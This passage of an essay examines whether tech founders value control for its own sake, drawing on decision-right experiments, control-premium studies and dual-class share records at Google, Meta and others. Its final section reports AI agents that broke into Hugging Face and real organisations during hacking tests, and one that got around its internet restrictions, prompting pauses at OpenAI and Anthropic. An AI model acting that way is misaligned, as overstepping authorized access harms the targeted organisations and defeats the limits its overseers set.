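If both players care only about their expected earnings and the principal keeps the right to decide, theory predicts that she will search hard enough to have a 45 percent chance of finding her 40-point card, and the agent hard enough to have a 35 percent chance of finding his favourite. There is a 19 percent chance that she finds nothing and he finds his favourite, which she then accepts for 35 points. Otherwise she takes the 10-point card. After the cost of searching, she can expect 23.3 points.

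If she hands over the right, the agent has more reason to search and searches at 55, while she cuts back to 25. She now usually gets 35 points instead of 40, but she ends up with the 10-point card less often and spends less on searching. The agent's expected earnings rise from 17.2 to 20.1 points and hers rise to 25.6, so she should delegate every time.

Principals delegated in only 43 percent of these rounds, and 40 percent of principals never delegated. The table shows all four versions of the game, which differed in how much each player earned from the other's favourite card.

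| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Should the principal delegate? | How often principals delegated | Average earnings if they kept the right | Average earnings if they delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | No | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | No | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Yes | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Yes | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

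In the last version, principals who delegated earned about 45 percent more than those who didn't. Principals chose whether to delegate, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search. Given those expectations, delegating would have paid in 92 percent of cases if the principal then searched a sensible amount, and in 75 percent even if she stopped searching. So most principals who kept the right did so for some reason other than expecting the agent to be lazy.

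Inexperience doesn't explain much of the reluctance to delegate either. In a 50-round game with a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5 percent of the time in the last 25 rounds.

Many principals seem to have disliked being overruled. If a principal delegated and the agent chose his own favourite, she earned 35 points whether or not she had found the cards herself. But she was less likely to delegate in the next round if she had found her own card and seen him reject it. In another version, principals never saw the cards, so the agent had nothing of theirs to reject. They delegated more often in that version, although delegating gained them less.

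Fehr and colleagues suggest that fear of regret could explain much of the reluctance to delegate, because a principal who found her card but was overruled knew exactly what she had lost by delegating. Such fear is a weaker motive than enjoying command. A founder who dreads watching his directors reject his plan may feel something similar.

The experiment also partly supports founders' demands for control. People with the decision right searched harder than was good for their own earnings, so a founder with firm control may work harder for everyone. But depending on the version of the experiment, 30 to 50 percent of people without the right didn't search at all, even though a little effort would almost always have paid. Investors who give a founder control might therefore find that the founder works harder but colleagues do less.

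### Putting a price on the right to decide

Principals in that game may also have kept the right to decide because they disliked risk or cared about what the agent earned. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised a way to rule out these explanations.

Their principals also chose between keeping a decision and delegating it, but now whoever made the decision also did all the work. In one game, a project paid the principal 220 points if it succeeded her way, 190 if it succeeded the agent's way and 100 if it failed. The chance of success depended on effort. If the principal kept control, she could expect at most 136 points, which required choosing a 60 percent chance of success and paying 36 points for the effort. If she delegated and the agent chose a 40 percent chance, she could also expect 136 points, because he paid for the effort.

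Each principal had to name the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over. If she cared only about her expected earnings, she would name 40. If she named 60, she was turning down every offer worth less than 154 points to keep a right worth 136, so she valued the right itself at about 18 points.

She might instead have named 60 because she disliked the gamble that delegating involved. Bartling and colleagues therefore later showed each principal her own choices as pairs of gambles, without saying where they came from or mentioning control. For each gamble, she named the certain payment she would accept in its place. If she had been indifferent between keeping control and delegating only because of risk or concern for the other player, she should have valued both gambles equally. If she valued the delegation gamble more highly, keeping control must have had some other attraction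 that the gambles lacked.

A large majority of participants valued the right to decide at more than it was expected to earn them. This is better evidence than the card game that people value control for its own sake, but it doesn't show what they want to control. The person with the right could determine both her own earnings and the agent's, and she may have valued only the control over her own.

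### Running one's own affairs or other people's

Protection from being fired may satisfy a founder who hates depending on others, but not one who enjoys deciding what happens to other people.

In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler asked people to bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also asked participants how likely each answer was to be right, to allow for overconfidence. If participants had cared only about money, these beliefs would have led them to bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of the expected earnings from these bets to avoid depending on someone else.

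The bets gave nobody power over the partner, so a wish to dominate can't explain the result. The preference also had limits. A 2012 draft of *The Control Premium* reports that when the 108 participants thought one player was over 20 percentage points likelier to be right than the other, they nearly always bet on that player. The bets paid $20, so going against their own estimate would have cost them more than $4 on average. A founder with this kind of preference would keep his job over a slightly better successor but give way to a much better one, if he could recognise the difference.

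*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) compared three possible motives for wanting control in experiments in France and Japan: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries put a significant value on having control. Self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect in either country.

*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker, Rink and colleagues, 2016) reports nine psychology studies of why people want powerful positions. People who associated power with autonomy wanted more of it, while those who associated it with influence over others did not. Gaining autonomy also reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not. The studies relied largely on self-reports, and people who enjoy ordering others about may not admit it, or may describe it as a desire for freedom.

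If founders are like the people in those studies, they should lose interest in extra votes once nobody can interfere with them. Musk doesn't fit this pattern well. His majority at SpaceX was already secure when he received votes on shares he hadn't earned, though he may have wanted the shares rather than the votes.

### Paying for influence over strangers

Other experiments have found that some people will pay for power over others even when it doesn't increase their own independence. In *Preferences for power* (2020), Pikulina and Tergiman used an experiment called the Power Game and reported that a substantial fraction of participants accepted lower pay in exchange for power over another person's outcome. Participants valued this power more when they determined the outcome directly, and its value also depended on how much discretion they had. Confusion and concern for the other person's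 welfare didn't explain their choices.

Everyone in the Power Game had some influence over another person, and the experiment measured how much they would pay for more influence. In *Who wants Power*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) asked whether people would pay to have any at all. They recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico.

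Each participant first made ten choices about how to divide points between two strangers. One option always gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave the first stranger 3,000 and the second an amount that changed from round to round. If a participant preferred the equal split whenever the second stranger would get less than 2,000 points, and the unequal split whenever he would get more, she was indifferent between the two when he would get exactly 2,000. In that case, she had no reason to care which option anyone chose.

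She then faced these two options for a new pair of strangers, and could choose between them herself or leave the choice to another participant. Over ten rounds, the price of making the choice herself varied, and in some rounds she would receive a bonus for it instead. She decided in private, so she couldn't impress anyone, and only the price or bonus affected her own pay.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz could identify a point of indifference for 1,514 of the participants. Of these, 41.4 percent would give up points to make the choice themselves, 39.8 percent would give up none either way, and 18.8 percent would give up points to avoid it. Those who wanted to choose would give up an average of 8.2 percent of the 2,000 points they had for this stage. The average for everyone, including those who wanted to avoid choosing, was 2.5 percent.

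This is the clearest evidence that many people want some influence over others for its own sake. A participant who was indifferent between the two options had no plan to carry out, and control gave her no extra independence. Some people's earlier choices were inconsistent, so they may have slightly preferred one option. Gomez-Martinez and Herz therefore also analysed the 1,005 people whose choices were fully consistent. Even so, a few people may have paid for control because they found it odd to join an experiment about choosing and then let someone else choose.

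The 2,000 points were worth about £1.67, so a typical person who wanted to choose would give up only about 14 pence. The strangers also couldn't object, so nobody had to overcome resistance. Someone who would pay a few pence to divide money between two anonymous people might not want to overrule a board or command robots.

However, the people who paid more gave less weight to equality when dividing the strangers' money, and were more likely to agree that rule by a strong leader or the army was a good way to govern a country. Both patterns remained after Gomez-Martinez and Herz allowed for age, income, education and broad personality traits. These are correlations across a large group, so we can't tell from an individual founder's politics whether he enjoys power.

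These results differ from those of the French and Japanese experiments, where only self-reliance mattered, most likely because a taste for power over others is common but weak. If two fifths of people will pay a little for it and a fifth will pay to avoid it, the average effect is small and easy to miss in an experiment that measures averages. The games also differed, and a person may enjoy dividing money between strangers without caring about power over a colleague.

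A newer experiment, *Allure of Power* (2025), separates the appeal of distributing money from the appeals of discretion and recognition. It also records how often people buy power and then don't use it. That measure comes closest to the case of Page and Brin, who have kept a majority of Alphabet's votes for years after giving up their executive jobs.

### What buyers pay for a controlling block

Sales of large blocks of shares involve far more money than any experiment. When someone buys enough shares to control a company, they often pay more per share than the stock exchange price. Economists treat the difference as an estimate of the private benefits of control, since a buyer would have no reason to pay extra for gains that every shareholder receives.

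Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, compared the price of each block with the exchange price two days after the sale was announced. By then, the exchange price should include any improvement that investors expect from the new owner. Their measure was:

**estimated private benefits = (block price − exchange price) ÷ exchange price × the block's share of the company**

Suppose a buyer pays $13 a share for 30 percent of a company, and the shares trade at $10 after the deal is announced. The buyer has paid a 30 percent premium on 30 percent of the shares, so the estimated private benefits of control are 9 percent of the company's value.

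Dyck and Zingales applied this measure to 393 sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. The average was 14 percent of a company's value, but country averages ranged from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil. In the United States it was only one or two percent.

None of these figures directly measures how much people enjoy control. A buyer may pay extra because control lets him employ his relatives, sell goods from his other businesses to the company or take its best opportunities for himself. He may also pay because he likes being in charge, and the price doesn't show how much he is paying for each. When Bebchuk and Kastiel attributed Musk's terms at SpaceX to private benefits, they mainly meant financial ones.

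Differences between countries suggest that much of the premium for control reflects money that a controlling shareholder can take out of the company. Dyck and Zingales found smaller premiums where the law protected small shareholders better, where more people read newspapers and where companies complied more with tax rules. All of these make it harder to take money out unnoticed, but none would obviously make running a company less enjoyable. They doubted that enjoyment alone could explain premiums worth many millions of dollars, though they thought it mattered in businesses such as sports and the media.

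The low American figure may understate how much pleasure American founders get from control. The data include only controlling holders who were willing to sell, and the founders who love control most are likely to refuse. The buyer and seller also bargain over the price, which may be well below the most the buyer would have paid.

Percentages can also mislead for very large companies. One percent of a company worth $2 trillion is $20 billion. A controller who takes money from the business may be able to take more as it grows, but there is no reason to think his pleasure in running it grows at the same rate.

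### Founders who keep the throne

Noam Wasserman, who has studied thousands of young American companies, argued in *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) that most founders eventually have to choose between being rich and being "king". A founder who wants a very valuable company needs investors and talented people, who usually demand shares and a say in decisions. Wasserman argued that founders who give up more tend to build companies so much more valuable that their smaller stake is worth more.

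In the same article, he reported on 212 start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and most of those who stepped down did so under pressure from investors. That makes a founder's fear of dismissal fairly reasonable.

Wasserman later measured the trade-off in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), using data on 6,130 American start-ups. He looked at whether the founder still controlled the board and whether the founder was still chief executive. Each kind of control was associated with a company value 17 to 22 percent lower. If the two reductions compound, a company worth $100 million with neither kind of founder control would be worth about $61 million to $69 million with both.

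That is a large price if founders are really paying it for control. But a company's weakness may be the reason its founder keeps control, rather than the result. Investors compete to put money into a promising company and can bring in an experienced chief executive, while the founder of a weak company may keep control because nobody has offered enough for it. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

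A founder can also end up richer by keeping control even if it makes the company less valuable. Suppose she has full control and owns half of a company worth $65 million, so her stake is worth $32.5 million. If giving up control would have left her with 30 percent of a company worth $100 million, her stake would have been worth $30 million. Her choice is therefore not evidence that she values control for its own sake. It would be evidence only if she had expected giving up control to make her richer, and many founders expect the opposite. Goshen and Hamdani's founder, for example, would keep control to get rich because she thinks her investors would sell too early.

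Unlike SpaceX or Anthropic, the start-ups Wasserman studied also depended on investors who could insist on a say. Founders of the largest AI companies have raised tens of billions of dollars while keeping control, so they may hardly ever have to choose between wealth and control. Whether special votes cost shareholders money over many years is a separate question, and the answer depends on how founders use those votes.

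### From ordinary people to AI founders

Participants in these experiments had very little money at stake. The Zurich students earned about $35 in a typical session, and the online participants in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment earned about £7. People often indulge a preference that costs a few pence but not one that costs a month's pay. Billionaires may be less sensitive to the cost, though, because another billion dollars changes little about how they live, while control of a company they founded may matter a great deal. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

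Founders are also unlikely to be typical. People who dislike taking orders have a reason to start companies, and founders who dislike managing people have a reason to leave before the company becomes large. Founders who still run huge companies therefore probably include a larger share of people who like control than a classroom in Zurich does. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested AI founders, and there are too few AI founders for a good sample.

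For the same reason, Gomez-Martinez and Herz's 41 percent should not replace the invented 20 percent in the earlier likelihood ratio calculations. The 41 percent includes anyone who would give up a few pence to choose between two options for strangers, which is very different from demanding control of a company.

Many ordinary people in the experiments mildly preferred to have control even when it gained them nothing, which rules out defending founders on the grounds that nobody sensible wants control except as a means to something else. It would be surprising if no founder shared this preference. But Musk, Zuckerberg or Amodei could share it with two fifths of the people in that experiment and still have asked for votes for entirely different reasons.

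## What founders have done with entrenched control

Several technology founders have held entrenched control for more than a decade, and their conduct is more direct evidence of what founders want than experiments with students and online volunteers. A founder who wanted control only to carry out one plan should care less about it once the plan has succeeded, so trying to keep it afterward suggests a desire for power itself. The test is imperfect, because a successful founder may want control to carry out another plan.

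### Google's non-voting shares

By 2012 Page and Brin's voting majority at Google was slowly shrinking. Their ten-vote shares became one-vote shares when they sold them, and Google was issuing one-vote shares to employees. In April they announced that every shareholder would receive one non-voting share for each share they already owned. Each founder could then sell half of his stake without losing any votes, and Google could pay employees in stock without diluting anyone's votes. Fortune (2013) put the two founders' combined stake at about 15 percent of the company.

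Page defended the plan in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*. He wrote that the original share structure had kept control with the management team, "in particular Eric, Sergey and I" (Eric Schmidt was Google's executive chairman). An extract printed by the Associated Press (2012) gives the example of Android, Google's phone software. The first handset took more than three years to ship, and the software needed three more to catch on. Impatient investors might well have cancelled it. But Google built Android under the old share structure, so the example supports the control the founders already had rather than a plan to make it last longer.

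Shareholders approved the plan in June 2012, but Bloxham (2012) pointed out in *Et tu, Google?* that the founders held a majority of the votes and could pass it without anyone else's consent.

Court documents later showed that Page feared Brin and Schmidt would sell their special shares and weaken his control, according to The Logic's *Google's Larry Page leveled 'veiled threat' over control of company*. Page had a majority only together with Brin, so he depended on Brin not to sell. The immediate danger was insiders who wanted cash, not a hostile investor, and those insiders could have slowed their loss of control by keeping their shares. The new shares let them sell and still keep their votes.

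Google paid $522 million to settle with the shareholders who sued over the plan. It would have owed $7.5 billion if the new shares had traded at least 5 percent below the voting ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CEO's fight for control could cost Google half a billion dollars*. Investors evidently put a low price on Google's votes, which makes sense when outsiders can't win anything with them.

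### Facebook's plan of 2016

Facebook proposed a similar plan in April 2016, which would have given every shareholder two non-voting shares for each share they held. Zuckerberg, the only shareholder with control of the company, could then have sold two thirds of his stake without losing a vote. He said he wanted to give his wealth away and keep control. Fortune (2016) reported that shareholders sued, arguing that the plan would in effect give him billions of dollars in shares for nothing.

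The plan would also have let Zuckerberg keep control if he ran for office, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Withdraws Reclassification of Non-Voting Shares*. Marc Andreessen, a director who was supposed to negotiate the terms for the other shareholders, told Zuckerberg in a message to define government service "without freaking out shareholders that you are losing commitment" (Fortune, 2016). A founder who leaves for government gives up his job, so job security can't explain this term. Zuckerberg may have wanted his plans to continue while he was away, or a company to come back to.

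Facebook dropped the proposal in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify, as Fox Business' *Facebook Abandons Plans to Change Share Structure, Avoiding Lawsuit* (2017) reported. He said he could pay for his philanthropy and "retain voting control of Facebook for 20 years or more", according to *CFO*. The share price had risen by more than 50 percent since the proposal, so he could raise the same money by selling a third fewer shares. The higher price and the prospect of cross-examination were both good reasons to change his mind. KTMC, a law firm for the shareholders, noted that its clients got essentially everything they could have won at trial.

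In 2017, Zuckerberg expected to keep control until at least 2037. Meta announced another plan for non-voting shares in October 2026, although his voting majority was in little danger. He seems to want to guide Meta for most of his life, not just until he finishes a particular product.

### Meta's spending and its child-safety settlement

Zuckerberg used his control most boldly after October 2021. He renamed the company Meta that month and spent more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. In October 2022 Altimeter, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, publicly asked him to cap that spending at $5 billion a year and cut staff costs by at least a fifth. The next month Meta laid off about 11,000 people, 13 percent of its staff, but kept funding virtual reality.

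Meta's shares rose from about $93 in November 2022 to $773 in July 2025, according to Mint's *Meta shares jump 4% as Facebook parent settles major teen addiction lawsuit* (2026). If shareholders had been able to dismiss Zuckerberg at $93, they might have missed this recovery. But the recovery doesn't vindicate the spending they objected to, because advertising had revived, Meta had cut costs as investors asked, and virtual reality was still losing billions. The shares later reached a record $796, but were below $520 at one point in 2026, while Meta was spending heavily on AI.

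Facebook's outside shareholders have repeatedly asked for one vote per share. In 2019 roughly four fifths of the votes they cast were in favour, and the proposal still failed. With 60.6 percent of the votes, Zuckerberg could defeat it even if every other shareholder supported it. Any founder sure of his plan might also refuse, so his refusal is little evidence of a desire for power. But it means that almost no amount of disagreement from his co-owners will persuade him to share control.

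In August 2026, a few days into a trial, Meta agreed to pay American states up to $17 billion over ten years. The states had accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding what it knew about the risks, which Meta denied (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). Unless a parent decides otherwise, Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. It must also give an independent auditor wide access to its information. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) reports that nearly every state and territory took part in the case.

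Shareholders had asked Meta for years to report on harm to children and set targets for reducing it. The board opposed their proposals, and Zuckerberg's votes were enough to defeat them. This counts against Page's 2004 argument that founders who are safe from outside pressure can put a responsibility to the world ahead of quick profits. Zuckerberg could have adopted the new limits at any time, whatever they cost in advertising revenue. Meta introduced some protections of its own, such as special Instagram accounts for teenagers in 2024, but it accepted changes on this scale only when the states took it to court.

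A company with one vote per share might have behaved no better than Meta, since ordinary shareholders also profit when children spend longer on an app. Comparing Meta with its main rivals can't show whether founder control made a difference, because founders also control Snap and Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and TikTok's parent company is private.

Through his 13.4 percent stake, Zuckerberg will bear about $2.3 billion of the $17 billion settlement, which is little compared with his wealth. Other shareholders will bear the rest. In an earlier case, shareholders sued him and other Meta leaders over privacy failures and at first sought $8 billion. The defendants settled for $190 million, which their liability insurance paid, according to Al Bayan's *زوكربيرغ تحت الضغط.. 190 مليون دولار لتفادي المحاكمة التاريخية*.

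### Founders who let go

Some founders have given up special votes when nobody could make them. In 2018, Mark Pincus converted his high-vote Zynga shares into ordinary ones, which cut his share of the votes from about 70 percent to about 10. His sunset clause was so weak that he could have kept the extra votes almost indefinitely. He had already handed the chief executive's job to someone else, and he evidently didn't need the votes for their own sake.

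Jeff Lawson's experience is less encouraging for a founder considering the same step. He co-founded Twilio, a communications software company whose special votes expired in June 2023 under a seven-year sunset clause. Activist investors then pressed for changes, and he stepped down as chief executive in January 2024. Investors want sunset clauses to have this effect, but a founder who fears dismissal will see Lawson's departure as proof that the votes had been protecting him.

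Few companies follow either example. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that only about 20 percent of dual-class companies merge their share classes within ten years of listing. Adams and Ferreira describe a study of 253 dual-class listings from the 1990s, in which 37 companies merged their classes within five years. Shares in those 37 companies gained 5 to 6 percent more than expected around the change. Their controllers had chosen to give up their extra votes, though, so other companies might not gain as much.

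It is unclear whether founders with special voting rights stay in the chief executive's job longer than other founders. Adams and Ferreira looked at companies that were still listed seven years after going public. Of the founders who had been chief executive at the start, 75 percent still held the post at dual-class companies and 67 percent at single-class ones. By their other measures, tenure at dual-class companies was not longer, and by some it was shorter. Cremers and colleagues counted any leadership position, including a board seat. After eight years, 88 percent of founders who had been managers at dual-class companies still held a leadership position, compared with 76 percent at single-class companies.

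Page and Brin kept their special votes when they left management in 2019. They had argued in 2012 that control belonged with Google's managers, so they could have let those votes expire when they left. Their departure counts against the idea that they love giving orders, and they have not publicly used their votes to overrule Pichai. They seem to want the final say in case they ever need it.

### Acquisitions, pay and the value of cash

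A few founders' stories can't show what special votes usually do to a company. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked for signs that insiders with extra votes benefit themselves at other shareholders' expense. They calculated the ratio of the insiders' share of the votes to their share of the equity. In their largest sample, insiders held on average 67 percent of the votes and 39 percent of the equity, and the ratio averaged 2.2. The table shows what they found when the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The standard deviation, which measures how much the ratio typically varies between companies, was about 2 in the cash and pay samples and 1.5 in the acquisitions sample.

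| What they measured, 1995–2003 | Sample | Difference when the ratio was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of cash | 503 companies | 8 cents less |
| Chief executive's annual pay | 150 companies | $1.05 million more, when the average was $3.5 million |
| Share price reaction to an acquisition | 410 acquisitions | About 1 percentage point lower over five days |
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of capital spending | 427 companies | 27 cents less |

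Insiders with a high ratio also seemed less willing to withdraw from unpopular acquisitions. Masulis and colleagues estimated that, of the acquisitions investors disliked most, companies in the lowest quarter by ratio would withdraw 9.3 percent and those in the highest quarter 0.6 percent.

Higher pay is hard to defend as part of a long-term plan. The other results are more ambiguous because they depend on share prices, which reflect what investors thought. A founder who completes an acquisition that investors dislike is using control for the purpose Zuckerberg describes. Even if the acquisition later succeeds, the initial fall in the share price still counts against the founder in this study.

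Adams and Ferreira add that the ratio of votes to equity can't separate the effect of having many votes from that of owning little equity. If a founder with 60 percent of the votes and 30 percent of the equity halves her equity and keeps her votes, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4, although she has no more power than before. Some of the harm may therefore come from small stakes, which would be a greater worry at Anthropic, where the founders own about a tenth of the company, than at SpaceX.

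### How the value changes as companies age

Cremers and colleagues matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies similar in industry, size, profitability and listing date. They compared Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. At the end of the listing year, it averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14 percent. About seven years after listing, the dual-class companies began to trade at a discount, which settled at about 0.2 in Tobin's Q. In two of the three further checks, the discount appeared only after nine years.

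This pattern fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's theory that founder control is useful at first and becomes costly later. The early premium was concentrated in companies with relatively young founders in top jobs. The gap between insiders' votes and their equity tended to widen as companies aged, and those where it widened lost more value.

But Cremers and colleagues warn that valuable companies may be better able to obtain special votes. Suppose that 50 promising companies would be worth $400 million each with equal votes and 50 ordinary ones $100 million each, and that special votes reduce any company's value by a tenth. Investors accept special votes at 40 of the promising companies and ten of the ordinary ones. The companies with special votes will then be worth $306 million on average and the others $160 million, even though special votes lowered the value of every company that adopted them.

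Matching companies by size and profit reduces this problem, but researchers cannot match them by how promising their founders seem. Matching also leaves out the companies most like SpaceX. Cremers and colleagues could not find a match for 132 dual-class companies, mainly because single-class companies tend to be smaller when they list.

### Why two studies of returns disagree

Investors in dual-class technology companies have done well by one measure. Ritter calculated three-year returns for companies that went public between 1980 and 2024, starting from the closing price on the first day of trading. The 309 dual-class technology companies returned 42.7 percent on average, 13.8 percentage points more than the market. The 3,025 single-class technology companies returned 19.7 percent, 15.4 points less than the market. Outside technology, both kinds of company did worse than the market, but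 dual-class companies still did better than single-class ones.

The two groups of technology companies differ in when they listed. By Ritter's counts, about 20 percent of the single-class listings took place in 1999 and 2000, around the peak of the dot-com boom, compared with 13 percent of the dual-class ones. In 2021, shortly before technology shares fell, the shares were 2 percent of single-class listings and 18 percent of dual-class ones. Comparing each company with the whole market doesn't correct for these differences in timing, because technology shares fell further than most.

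The index company MSCI reached the opposite conclusion for very large listings in *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), which covers companies that raised at least $1 billion between 2011 and 2021. The 30 companies whose controllers held a larger share of the votes than of the equity trailed the market by a median of 22.4 percentage points a year through the end of 2025, compared with 16 points for 30 single-class companies. Among companies with full price records, 79 percent of the first group and half of the second lost more than 70 percent of their value at some point.

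Both results could be right. Ritter's figures are averages, which a few enormous successes can raise, while MSCI's medians describe the company in the middle. If founder control leads to bigger bets, it could produce more disasters as well as a few companies like Meta, one of only four in MSCI's first group to beat the market. But MSCI's groups are small, and some of its controllers are parent companies or private equity firms. Neither study can reveal a founder's motive, since someone who loves power may also be good at business.

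### Who paused AI development in 2026

Financial returns also can't show whether founder control makes AI safer. If only a founder with secure votes could risk holding back a dangerous model, we would expect companies without such a founder to have released theirs in 2026.

OpenAI, where no founder has super-voting shares, paused or delayed work on its models several times. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks afterward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September another agent got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to the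 Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The founders did not yet have a guaranteed majority when they paused this work, because the special share that gives them one took effect only when Anthropic listed in November.

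Zuckerberg, who does have a majority of the votes at Meta, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He therefore had a reason to present Meta as careful enough already.

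OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions show that a company can pause even when no founder holds a voting majority, but they don't show that ordinary shareholders would have tolerated the same delays. A foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust could choose most of Anthropic's, so both companies had some protection from investors. A fair test would need a company that faced similar danger and competition but whose shareholders could replace the board.

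Even with such a company, there would be only four cases. OpenAI and Anthropic also acted after their models had already broken into other organisations' systems, when lawmakers and the public were watching. Acting then is easier to justify to investors than a delay over a risk nobody else can see, which is when founders say they most need protection. Companies also announce the models they hold back, but outsiders rarely learn which released models should have been delayed.

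Zuckerberg held a secure majority of Meta's votes when the company delayed Muse and during the years it resisted shareholders' proposals on child safety. Both outcomes depended on what he considered dangerous, and the other shareholders could not have outvoted him if he was wrong.
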